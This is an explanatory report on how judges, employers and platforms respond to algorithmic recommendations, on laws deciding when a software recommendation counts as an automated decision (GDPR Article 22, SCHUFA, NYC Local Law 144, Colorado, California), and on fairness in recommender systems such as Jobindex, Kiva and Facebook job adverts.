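McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, analyze what happens when people are penalized for going against a recommendation and being wrong. The penalty might be an audit or bad publicity. It might also be psychological, because people tend to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain and may judge gains and losses relative to the recommended action.

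In their model, a judge weighs the cost of jailing someone who would have behaved well, *J*, against the cost of releasing someone who goes on to offend or miss court, *R*. If the tool recommends detention, a bad release also costs the judge an extra amount, *E*. The judge releases a defendant only if the chance of a bad outcome is no higher than:

***J* / (*J* + *R* + *E*)**

If *J* is 1, *R* is 4 and *E* is 0, the judge releases anyone whose risk is 20% or less. If *E* is 5, the limit falls to 10%. A judge who has read the file, heard the defendant and taken the tool's advice into account might put the risk at 15%. That judge would release the defendant if the recommendation were only information (*E* = 0), but orders detention when *E* is 5.

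The court then loses what the judge learned from the hearing. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the loss can be large enough for people to make worse decisions with a recommendation than with none. In their model, this can't happen if people treat a recommendation purely as information and interpret it correctly.

McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that the best recommendation is often different from the decision the tool should make if it were acting alone. If judges are too reluctant to overrule advice to detain, the tool should generally recommend release in some cases where it would otherwise have recommended detention. It could also return "don't know" when the evidence is unclear, leaving the judge free to decide. McLaughlin and Spiess also suggest withholding some risk scores in borderline cases, because a high score can act as a recommendation even when nobody calls it one.

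A "don't know" option seems the easiest of these to defend in public. A court that adjusted its recommendations to offset judges' fear of blame would have to estimate how afraid they were, and defendants might reasonably object to a tool that hid its real assessment. The model also assumes that the designer and the judge agree on how bad each kind of error is. In Kentucky, legislators wanted more leniency than judges were showing, so the law was partly intended to produce what the model treats as following advice too closely.

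### How often judges override, and how well

Judges still depart from recommendations often. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where a tool recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18% of its recommendations, including about 12% of those to release and over half of those to detain. Because the tool recommended release far more often, a large share of overrides made the outcome harsher. In 1,000 typical cases, judges would reject about 100 of 840 recommendations to release and 80 or more of 160 to detain.

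The recommendations still seemed to matter. Release rates fell by nearly 14 points where the tool's advice switched from release to detention. However, the risk score that judges saw also rose to its highest level there, so this figure, unlike the Kentucky estimate, combines the effects of the score and the recommendation.

Angelova and colleagues assessed the quality of the overrides by comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 130 of them miss court or get arrested. If only 110 of the 800 people the tool ranked safest would have done so, the judge's choices were worse than the tool's. Nobody can observe what detained people would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it using the court's roughly random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges.

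By this measure, 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than random choice would have. Overrides raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points. In a later version, Angelova and colleagues (2023) also surveyed the judges about how they decided on money bail. Less accurate judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, while more accurate judges paid more attention to mental health, drug use and what defendants could afford.

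A judge might override a recommendation for reasons unrelated to prediction, such as the effect of jail on a defendant's children. The comparison would then make a difference in values look like a lack of skill. Angelova and colleagues answer that the law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The researchers also found similar results when they counted only missed court dates or only new arrests. The comparison is therefore a fair test of judges' legal task, although it still relies on arrests to measure crime.

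Judges' behavior around elections is the clearest sign that they care about protecting themselves from blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. A mistake can do a judge more political damage just before an election, even though the election date does not affect a defendant's risk. Someone could therefore stay in jail because they were arrested shortly before the judge's election.

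### How different readings produce unfairness

Designers often leave facts out of a tool because they expect the person using it to fill them in. Suppose a tool recommends detaining a defendant because he missed three court dates, and his lawyer explains that he was in hospital each time. The designers expected the judge to take such explanations into account. If the judge treats the recommendation as an order, or is afraid to depart from it, the defendant goes to jail despite the explanation.

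Even a miscalculated recommendation can change a decision. Albright cites a study of sentencing guidelines by Shawn Bushway and colleagues, in which arithmetic errors that raised or lowered the recommended sentence affected the sentences judges imposed. By contrast, Angelova and colleagues cite research on a child maltreatment hotline where staff were more likely to override recommendations that the software had calculated incorrectly.

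A company can also use the word "recommendation" to play down its responsibility. After Obermeyer and colleagues found racial bias in a health programme's patient selection, the developer replied that the tool's recommendation was "just one of many data elements" available to those choosing patients. Albright's results on judges suggest that a recommendation can have a large effect even when the reader has plenty of other information. Doctors may respond differently, but the developer would need evidence that they do.

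Unfairness can also arise when people follow the same recommendation more often for some groups than for others. In earlier drafts of the Kentucky study, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores had similar chances of release without money bail before the law. The recommendation then raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants, opening a gap between people with identical scores. Most of this gap arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Inequality across the state could therefore have grown even if each judge treated Black and white defendants alike. This comparison deserves less confidence than Albright's main result because her April 2025 version does not include it.

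Making judges obey every recommendation would remove this kind of gap, but it would pass on any unfairness in the recommendations. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* estimates that a machine-learning tool applied to New York City data would recommend release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants who were equally likely to miss court or reoffend, even though its training data did not include race. Good overrides can reduce racial gaps like this one. In the mid-Atlantic city, the most accurate judges narrowed the difference in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, while the less accurate judges widened it.

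### Ignored recommendations and lenient ones

Some critics of risk tools think the main problem is that judges don't follow them. The Intercept (2020) reported that the rate of release without bail in Kentucky rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the state made risk assessments mandatory, but argued that judges who seemed to ignore recommendations had undercut what little success the tools had. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation.

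This is compatible with Albright's findings. An increase of 15 points from 31% is large, but it still leaves about half of the defendants covered by the recommendation facing money bail. The American Constitution Society counted everyone who got out of jail, including people who paid bail. Some defendants whom judges released without money bail after the law would probably have paid and gone home under the old system, so the law may have saved them money without changing whether they were in jail.

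For other defendants, a lenient recommendation could make a great difference. McKay describes a Kentucky man, arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges, who spent 83 days in jail before trial because he could not pay $7,500. Judges who fear blame have a reason to set bail in such cases. A recommendation to release gives them some protection if they don't set bail, so it can help defendants even if judges follow it for selfish reasons.

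The influence of recommendations can also work against people when officials change the advice. Albright cites David Hausman's research on US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which removed release recommendations from its tool for deciding whom to detain. Release rates then fell by half, although the agency also changed the tool's predictions at the same time.

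## When the law treats a recommendation as a decision

Many laws give people fewer rights when software recommends something than when it decides. A job applicant rejected by software alone may have a right to an explanation, a review by a person or the results of a bias audit, but she may have none of these rights if a recruiter made the final choice. This gives organisations a reason to describe their software as advice, as Amsterdam did with its welfare-check algorithm.

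Laws differ on when a software recommendation counts as a decision. Some apply only if no human was really involved, others apply if someone relied heavily on the software, and the broadest apply if the software helped at all.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the European rule on automated decisions to a French law of 1978, which prohibited courts from judging a person's behaviour by automated processing alone. The current form of the rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way.

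There are three exceptions. An organisation can automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision. Other articles entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

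Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an employer could try to avoid it by having someone click "approve" on every rejection. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities issued in 2017 rule this out by requiring human involvement to be more than a token review.

The Court of Justice decided a harder case in December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

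In CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the court worked through three conditions:

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay.
2. **It must be based solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA produced its scores automatically.
3. **It must affect the person significantly.** The German court had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low.

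Producing the score was therefore a decision in itself, because it played a determining role in whether the customer got credit.

The court also gave a practical reason. If the law had treated only the bank as making a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA. She could have asked the bank, but a bank generally does not know how the agency calculates its scores.

The judgment makes it much harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve the final decision. The court asked whether SCHUFA produced the score automatically, not whether the bank refused the loan automatically, and having a bank employee sign each refusal does not change how the score was produced.

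It is less clear how much reliance is enough. The phrase "draws strongly" came from the German court's question, and Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court of Justice relied on that court's description of what lenders do. A bank that refuses 98% of people with low scores fits that description, but one that refuses 60% after reading their bank statements may not, and the Court of Justice set no threshold. SCHUFA's own legal duties depend on which of its customers rely too much on its scores, but it might not be able to tell.

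The court did not ban credit scores. An agency can still rely on one of the exceptions, but the German court doubted that German law provided one, because the statute regulated how companies use a score, not how an agency produces it.

### The Uber fine and the plan to rewrite Article 22

A later ruling, C-203/22, made the right to an explanation more useful. According to Rijo, the Court of Justice held in February 2025 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must submit its claim to an authority or a court instead of refusing to answer, as SCHUFA had. In May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

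In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions, after complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The case involved no recommendation. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French authority that worked on the case, says the Dutch authority counted these as automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention".

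The official summary, EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October, states that the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, that Uber has stopped the violations, and that the company has appealed. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber told Reuters its policies include human reviews. The decision may not have been solely automated if a person checked the evidence before an account went offline. But if a driver could only ask for a review afterwards, the software had already made the decision, and the driver had already lost income.

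EU legislators may soon change Article 22. The European Commission wants to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that organisations may make them under certain conditions. The three exceptions would stay, but wording the rule as a permission might weaken the court's reading in the SCHUFA judgment, which treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. The EU's data protection bodies want to keep the prohibition, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. In their press release, EDPB and EDPS (2026) called for clarification to make the changes "meaningful and legally sound".

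The member states have moved some way towards this position. The digital rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to leave Article 22's structure alone. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, also kept the article worded as a right. But its introductory text would make the contract exception easier to use, because automation could count as necessary even if a human could have made the same decision. A bank with a hundred loan officers could then argue that it needed to automate loan refusals.

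None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Cornelißen reports in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The UK has already gone further, and since February 2026 has generally allowed significant automated decisions with safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records.

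### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software whose score, classification or recommendation is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in advance. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The law sets no pass mark, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool after publishing a bad result.

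"Substantially assist" sounds broad, and a tool that sorts a thousand CVs for a recruiter would seem to qualify. But the city's rules give the phrase a much narrower meaning. They cover a tool only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person

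If an employer gives equal weight to a software score and an interview, the tool falls outside the second condition because the score does not outweigh the interview, even though the score accounts for half of the result.

A tool's stated weight can also differ from its actual influence. Suppose interviews count for 75% of the total and the software score for 25%. If the interviewer gives every candidate eight out of ten, the software score alone determines the ranking, though the employer could still truthfully say that the interview had three times the weight.

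In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The employers with no audit report, about 95% of the total, did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that their software did not substantially assist them. Employers make that judgment themselves and do not have to publish it. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was never covered by it.

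*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city had done little to check whether companies were complying. The responsible department received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department.

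Relying on complaints was always likely to fail here because candidates learn about a tool mainly from the notice. An employer that illegally omits the notice therefore also makes a complaint less likely.

### When the vendor may be liable

A US lawsuit raises the question of who is responsible for a recommendation. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

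Workday argued that it only supplied software and that its customers decided whom to hire. In July 2024, federal judge Rita Lin allowed the main claims to go ahead. She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, but held that it could be liable as the employers' agent because they had allegedly handed over to it their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and moving others forward. According to Mobley, the software was "participating in the decision-making process". Lin contrasted this with an employer filtering candidates in a spreadsheet, which only applies the employer's own criteria.

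The ruling did not depend on whether a human made the final decision, so Workday could not avoid the claim just by calling its output a recommendation. But Lin had to assume at that stage that Mobley's allegations were true. The software would be more like the spreadsheet if evidence showed that it only applied rules chosen by each employer.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. The ruling was not a finding of discrimination. The group could be very large, since Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period. Workday was still facing litigation in June 2026, when *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) described an applicant's accusation that its software had blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him.

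In January 2026, two other job applicants sued Eightfold, another hiring software company, in California. They argue that its scores are consumer reports, like those that credit agencies sell, so their case does not depend on calling a score a decision. If a court agrees, applicants could have rights to see and correct the information behind a score, no matter who made the final choice. Like the SCHUFA judgment, the argument would give people rights against the company that produced the score.

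### Colorado and California

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend to them. An output could meet this test by assisting with a decision, if it could alter the result. After businesses objected, legislators postponed the law and then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law applies from January 2027 to systems that "materially influence" such a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, which it can do by ranking or scoring people. This test is narrower than the old one because it excludes outputs that could have changed the result but did not. The law still covers many systems that leave the final choice to a person.

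California has two thresholds, and an employer's use of a tool can meet one but not the other. The state privacy regulator's rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, meaning the business uses the output without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. An earlier draft also covered tools that were a key factor in a human's decision, but the regulator dropped this after businesses complained. The duties begin on January 1, 2027.

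California's civil rights regulator chose a much lower threshold. Since October 2025, its employment rules have covered any computational process that makes a decision or "facilitates" one by a human. The two regulators' different jobs help explain the gap. The privacy rules give people new rights, such as notice and in some cases an opt-out, so a low threshold would create a lot of new work. The civil rights rules mostly clarify how existing discrimination law applies to software, and employers already had to obey that law however they made decisions.

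### An applicant ranked 400th

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job. Software from an outside vendor ranks them, and a recruiter opens the first 50 applications and hires someone. Nobody opens the application of the woman ranked 400th. The recruiter looks at the application of the man ranked 45th for ten seconds before rejecting him.

No court has ruled on these facts, so the answers in the table are only the most likely readings.

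| Rule | Threshold | Ranked 400th, never opened | Ranked 45th, opened for ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated | Probably covered | Only if the review was a token one |
| SCHUFA judgment | User draws strongly on a score | Probably covered | Perhaps, if low-ranked people almost never succeed |
| Local Law 144, wording of the law | Substantially assists or replaces | Covered | Probably covered |
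| Local Law 144, city rules | Sole or weightiest factor, or overrules others | Probably covered | Only if the rank counted most or overruled something |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Materially influences | Probably covered | Only if the rank affected the rejection |
| California privacy rules, from 2027 | No real human involvement | Probably covered | Depends on what the recruiter knew and considered |
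| California employment rules | Facilitates a human decision | Covered | Covered |

The woman is probably covered even by the narrow tests, because no human considered her. The employer could object that a human decided to stop reading after 50 applications, but that decision was the same for everyone, and only the software determined that she would fall below the cutoff. The employer might also argue that it never made a decision about her. This argument is weak in the EU because the court in SCHUFA interpreted "decision" broadly, and the GDPR's introductory text gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 is meant to cover.

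The tests differ much more over the man ranked 45th. The recruiter may have noticed that he lacked a licence the job required, in which case a human rejected him for a good reason. Or she may have seen the number 45, assumed he was weak and closed the file. An outsider couldn't tell which happened, because a log of her clicks would show ten seconds either way.

Both applicants receive the same email, so neither knows whether the law treats the recommendation about them as a decision. They would need an explanation of how their applications were handled to find out whether they have a right to one. A log could at least settle the woman's case, because it would show that nobody had opened her application.

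### How broad the definition should be

Supporters of narrow definitions worry that a broad one would cover almost everything. Sorting a list by application date or searching for the word "nurse" also affects whom a recruiter reads first. If employers had to audit tools like these, they would spend money on paperwork that protected nobody. Applicants might also get so many notices that they stopped reading them.

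Narrow definitions can also encourage real human review. A company that avoids a rule by giving a trained person the time and authority to overrule the software does much of what the rule was meant to achieve. This only works if the definition excludes token reviews, as the EU guidelines and California's privacy rules do. Companies can also tell more easily whether a narrow rule applies to them, since they usually know whether anyone looked at a file but may not know whether their staff relied on a score "strongly".

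The argument for broad definitions is that a recommendation can change a decision even when a person remains in charge, as it did for judges in Kentucky. Someone who loses a job because a recruiter trusted a bad score is no better off than someone the software rejected directly. Narrow definitions also give employers a reason to add a person to the process even if that person does nothing useful, which outsiders can rarely check.

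Much of the disagreement goes away if different duties have different thresholds. Telling applicants that software ranked them costs an employer little, so a broad definition makes sense for notices. An annual independent audit costs more, and a ban on automated decisions can rule out a whole way of working, so it makes more sense to limit audits and bans to tools with a large influence. New York City uses one narrow definition for both its notice and its audit, so an employer that decides it doesn't need an audit also doesn't have to tell applicants about the software.

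## Fairness in systems that rank and recommend

For a judge, a recommendation is a proposed action, but on a job site or social network it is usually an item, person or advert that software has chosen to show someone. Software that makes or orders these choices is called a recommender system. These systems rarely refuse anyone anything, but people lose out when others never see them, like an applicant ranked 400th whose file no recruiter opened, or when they never see something they might have wanted.

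### What "recommended for you" means

When a platform labels something "Recommended for you", it has calculated something much narrower than what a friend means by recommending a restaurant, though the two sound like the same kind of advice. The friend has probably eaten there and thinks you would like it. Facebook can pick the users most likely to click on an advert. Jobindex, which runs Denmark's largest job portal, estimates how well the text of a CV matches that of a job advert. Kiva, a charity that lets people lend small sums online, suggests loans similar to ones a lender has funded before.

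These predictions are not endorsements, but a Kiva lender might assume a recommended loan is safe when the site recommended it only because the lender likes to support farmers. Some lenders already misjudge the risk. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) quotes an employee who recalled people losing money on Kiva without having understood that they could.

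People who work with rankings can misread them too. Kaya and Bogers (2025), in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, asked people at Jobindex to imagine searching for an IT manager and finding only men among the top results. A product manager assumed the men were better qualified. Two recruiters thought the order would depend only on their own search terms. With a recommender like Jobindex's, the order could also depend on how closely the wording of each CV happened to match the advert.

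### Dividing ten places

A ranking affects several parties, and researchers call the attempt to treat them all fairly "multi-sided fairness". On a hiring platform, recruiters want good candidates near the top, candidates want a fair chance of being noticed, and the company running it wants recruiters to keep paying. These interests can conflict even in a very short list.

Suppose a recruiter gets a list of ten candidates, five from group A and five from group B. Each candidate in A has a 60% chance of suiting the job, and each candidate in B has a 40% chance. The recruiter always opens the first CV, opens the second 90% of the time, the third 80% of the time, and so on down to 10% for the last. A candidate's exposure is the chance that the recruiter opens their CV.

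| Rule | Order | CVs opened from A | CVs opened from B | Suitable candidates among those opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | AAAAABBBBB | 4.0 | 1.5 | 3.00 |
| Exposure in proportion to merit | ABAABABABB | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.86 |
| Equal exposure | ABBAABBAAB, with A and B swapped in every second list | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

The last three columns are averages over many lists. The first rule is best for the recruiter, but it exaggerates the difference between the groups. Candidates in A are one and a half times as likely to suit the job, but they get almost three times the exposure. The second rule gives them exactly one and a half times the exposure. Under the third, a candidate in A could fairly complain that weaker candidates sometimes rank higher.

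The exaggeration is worse when the groups are nearly equal. If the chances of being suitable were 51% for group A and 49% for group B, sorting by relevance would still rank all of group A above group B, and 4.0 of the 5.5 CVs opened would be from group A. Compared with equal exposure, the recruiter would find one more suitable candidate in every 40 lists, while group B would lose almost half of its exposure.

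Exposure in proportion to merit, which seems the natural compromise, depends on measuring merit correctly. If candidates in B really had a 60% chance of suiting the job and the software underestimated them, this rule would carry part of the error into their exposure. Equal exposure would avoid that, but only by ignoring the scores.

Relevance to the user is a weaker defence when a system ranks people and the user's tastes may be prejudiced. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) discusses a Dutch dating app whose company suspected its algorithm of discriminating against dark-skinned users. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that the suspicion was justified and that the company had to prevent the discrimination. An app that learned from its users' past choices might predict their choices very well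 and still show some people to hardly anyone.

### What job seekers, recruiters and companies want

At Jobindex, software suggests candidates from a database of more than 160,000 CVs before a recruiter starts searching. The recruiter then encourages the best candidates to apply. Kaya and Bogers interviewed nine job seekers, ten recruiters, 16 other Jobindex employees and representatives of five companies that hire.

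When asked what fairness meant, most people in every group talked about qualifications. They said age, gender and origin should make no difference if a candidate can do the job. Beyond that, their answers depended on what they stood to lose. Three job seekers wanted companies to tell them why they had been turned down, which one of them called "a decent reject". Reordering a list of candidates would not give them that feedback. A recruiter thought it unfair to waste candidates' time on jobs that would never lead to an interview. Two sales managers thought small companies should reach the same qualified candidates as large ones.

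When Kaya and Bogers asked how someone could check a list of 20 recommended candidates for unfairness, people who had talked about treating individuals alike began to compare groups. One recruiter said that if half of the available candidates were women but women made up 18 of the 20 on the list, "then there is a problem". A job seeker said that if five of 25 qualified candidates were women, one in five of those contacted should be women too.

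This fits conditional demographic parity, a measure that compares selection rates only among qualified people. But Kaya and Bogers point out that judging by qualifications can also be unfair, since women may have different experience because men have long dominated a field. Only one of the 40 people fully supported equal quotas.

The change of mind makes sense, because nobody can tell from a single candidate's place whether a ranking is biased. A researcher who had asked only the first question would have missed this change, as in the food charity interviews.

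Jobindex staff who used ranked lists knew that position mattered. One described working down from the top and stopping at 30 qualified people, though the next page might hold just as many. A recruiter admitted to getting distracted at about the twentieth CV. A measure that only counts the women on a list would miss the disadvantage of placing them all at the bottom. Kaya and Bogers suggest a measure called skew, which compares a group's share of the ranked results with its share of the available candidates. In the ten-place example, sorting by relevance gives group B none of the first five places, although it makes up half of the pool.

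Some of the unfairness had little to do with software. Employees said that customers had asked them not to send new graduates, people close to retirement or women with small children. Of the 246 job seekers who answered the study's recruitment survey, 30% said they had been treated unfairly while looking for work, and they most often suspected that their age was the reason. Even a perfectly balanced list would not help an older candidate the employer had already ruled out.

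The interviews came from one agency in one country, and Kaya works for that agency. Nobody has yet tested the suggested measures on the agency's recommendations as part of this research, so the study shows what people wanted from the list but not whether it was fair.

### Lending on Kiva

Kiva's 2.1 million lenders have funded $2.4 billion of loans to borrowers in 79 countries, most often $25 at a time. Local organisations help borrowers apply, and lenders choose from the loans they see on the site or in emails. A borrower whose loan the site rarely shows may not get the money.

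Kaya and Bogers mention an earlier study in which Jessie Smith and colleagues interviewed 23 Kiva employees about what fairness meant for lenders, borrowers and the local partners. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues followed this with three workshops between December 2024 and June 2025, in which nine employees from five departments worked out how to arrange search results for a new lender and choose loans to email to an existing one. Both studies relied on staff to speak for lenders, borrowers and partners, because the researchers had no access to lenders' details and reaching borrowers around the world would have been difficult. Neither study therefore shows what borrowers themselves consider fair.

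The employees disagreed about how far Kiva should intervene. One suggested rotating loans, as a farmers' market moves vendors between stalls so that everyone gets a good spot at some point. Another asked how much Kiva wanted "to play God" by telling lenders which loans were fair or valuable, when it could give them filters and let them choose. But Kiva would still have to decide the order of the filtered loans, so leaving the choice to lenders would not make it neutral.

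Rotation would give loans equal exposure, but borrowers may still not have equal chances of being funded. At $25 per lender, a $500 loan needs 20 lenders and a $5,000 loan needs 200. If the site shows both loans to the same number of people over the same number of days, the larger one is much more likely to run out of time before it is funded. An employee made the general point that treating every loan the same may be unfair when the loans differ.

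Personalised suggestions raised a similar conflict. Some employees worried that a lender who saw only familiar kinds of loans would end up in an "echo chamber". Others thought that familiar loans kept lenders coming back, which would bring in more money for borrowers overall. One employee admitted that this meant "privileging some loans over others". All three workshops still chose three signs of fairness to monitor, and a popular one was how many visitors become regular lenders. On its own, this is a weak measure of fairness to borrowers, because lending could grow while the site kept hiding the same people.

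Employees also raised concerns that no measure of exposure would capture. A clear photograph of a smiling face may attract more money than a blurred one, and one employee thought that this was "not really fair" to the other borrowers. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues therefore want Kiva to track how it portrays borrowers and how it makes its choices, as well as who gets funded. They propose a dashboard that shows these separately, rather than a single combined score, so that staff can debate them using the same information. This suits Kiva because its employees understand the options and still rank them differently.

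### Facebook's job adverts

In 2016 ProPublica revealed that Facebook let advertisers of jobs and housing exclude people by characteristics such as gender and race. Facebook eventually removed the option, but according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021), the US housing department then sued, alleging that Facebook's software was excluding people from housing adverts even when the advertiser had not chosen to exclude them.

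*New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) tested this with job adverts. Global Witness, a campaign group, paid Facebook to show real vacancies and asked only that they go to adults in a particular country. Facebook makes advertisers choose an objective, and the group chose one that sends adverts to the people most likely to click.

Ekklesia reports that across six countries, men made up 91% of the people who saw adverts for mechanics, while women made up 79% of those who saw adverts for preschool teachers. In the Netherlands, 97% of the people who saw an advert for a receptionist were women. In France, according to Napolitano, women made up 93% of those who saw the preschool teacher adverts and 6% of those who saw the mechanic adverts.

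The test shows who saw the adverts but not why. Men may click on mechanics' jobs more often, and software that learned from those clicks could produce a gap without using anyone's gender directly. Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, isolated the effect of gender by giving China's four largest job boards male and female profiles that were otherwise identical. The gaps were small. Jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less and required 0.9% less experience, and their adverts were slightly more likely to mention qualities such as patience or beauty. Facebook's much larger gaps may therefore be due in large part to differences in what men and women do online, although the two studies looked at different platforms and countries.

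Even then, the gaps could still be unlawful as indirect discrimination. On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta, Facebook's owner, had discriminated in this way. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains that the test results created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. Meta had acknowledged that gender could be one of the algorithm's inputs. Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* reports that the institute held that the company should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm. The ruling is not binding, but a court would have to consider it. Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* cites a lawyer for one of the complainants as saying that the institute found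 no discrimination by age.

France's equalities regulator, the Défenseur des Droits, also found indirect discrimination in October 2025. It recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report on its actions, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options.

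### When a relevant advert discriminates

Meta said in its defence that its software looks for the people most interested in an advert, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one. The company also says that it does not let advertisers target job adverts by gender. This is a good answer to ProPublica's 2016 complaint, but Facebook's software chose a male or female audience for Global Witness's adverts without being asked to.

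Suppose 8% of men and 4% of women would click on a job advert for a mechanic, and a garage pays to show it to 1,000 people. Showing it only to men would bring 80 clicks, and showing it to 500 men and 500 women would bring 60. Software that knew only users' gender and tried to get the most clicks would show it to no women, even though a third of the people interested in the job may be women. Its predictions would be correct, and the advert would be relevant to the people who saw it. If the software then learned from the results, it would be learning from men's clicks alone.

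As in the ten-place list, a moderate difference between groups becomes near-total exclusion because the software always gives priority to the group more likely to click. "Relevant" describes how well an advert matches the people who see it, but whether the delivery discriminates also depends on the people who don't see it, including the 4% of women who would have clicked.

The magazine comparison leaves these women out. Someone who wants to see adverts for running shoes can buy a sports magazine, but a woman on Facebook does not know which vacancies the site is showing to men. A click is also weak evidence that a person could do the job. But a woman who misses one advert can still search a job site, so the harm may be small. The harm grows if the same thing happens with every mechanic's job, or if employers come to rely on Facebook to find applicants.

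Reducing the gap may lose advertisers clicks. In the example, an even split loses the garage a quarter of its clicks, and a small business might reasonably object. But Facebook knows far more about its users than their gender, so it could look for the women most likely to be interested and lose fewer clicks. The Dutch institute's demand that Meta monitor and adjust its algorithm also allows a less than even split. Dotto reports that Meta has already changed how it delivers housing, job and credit adverts in the United States after lawsuits there. A campaigner at Global Witness called it "outrageous" that the company had not made the same changes everywhere.

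## Amsterdam's welfare-check algorithm, from design to withdrawal

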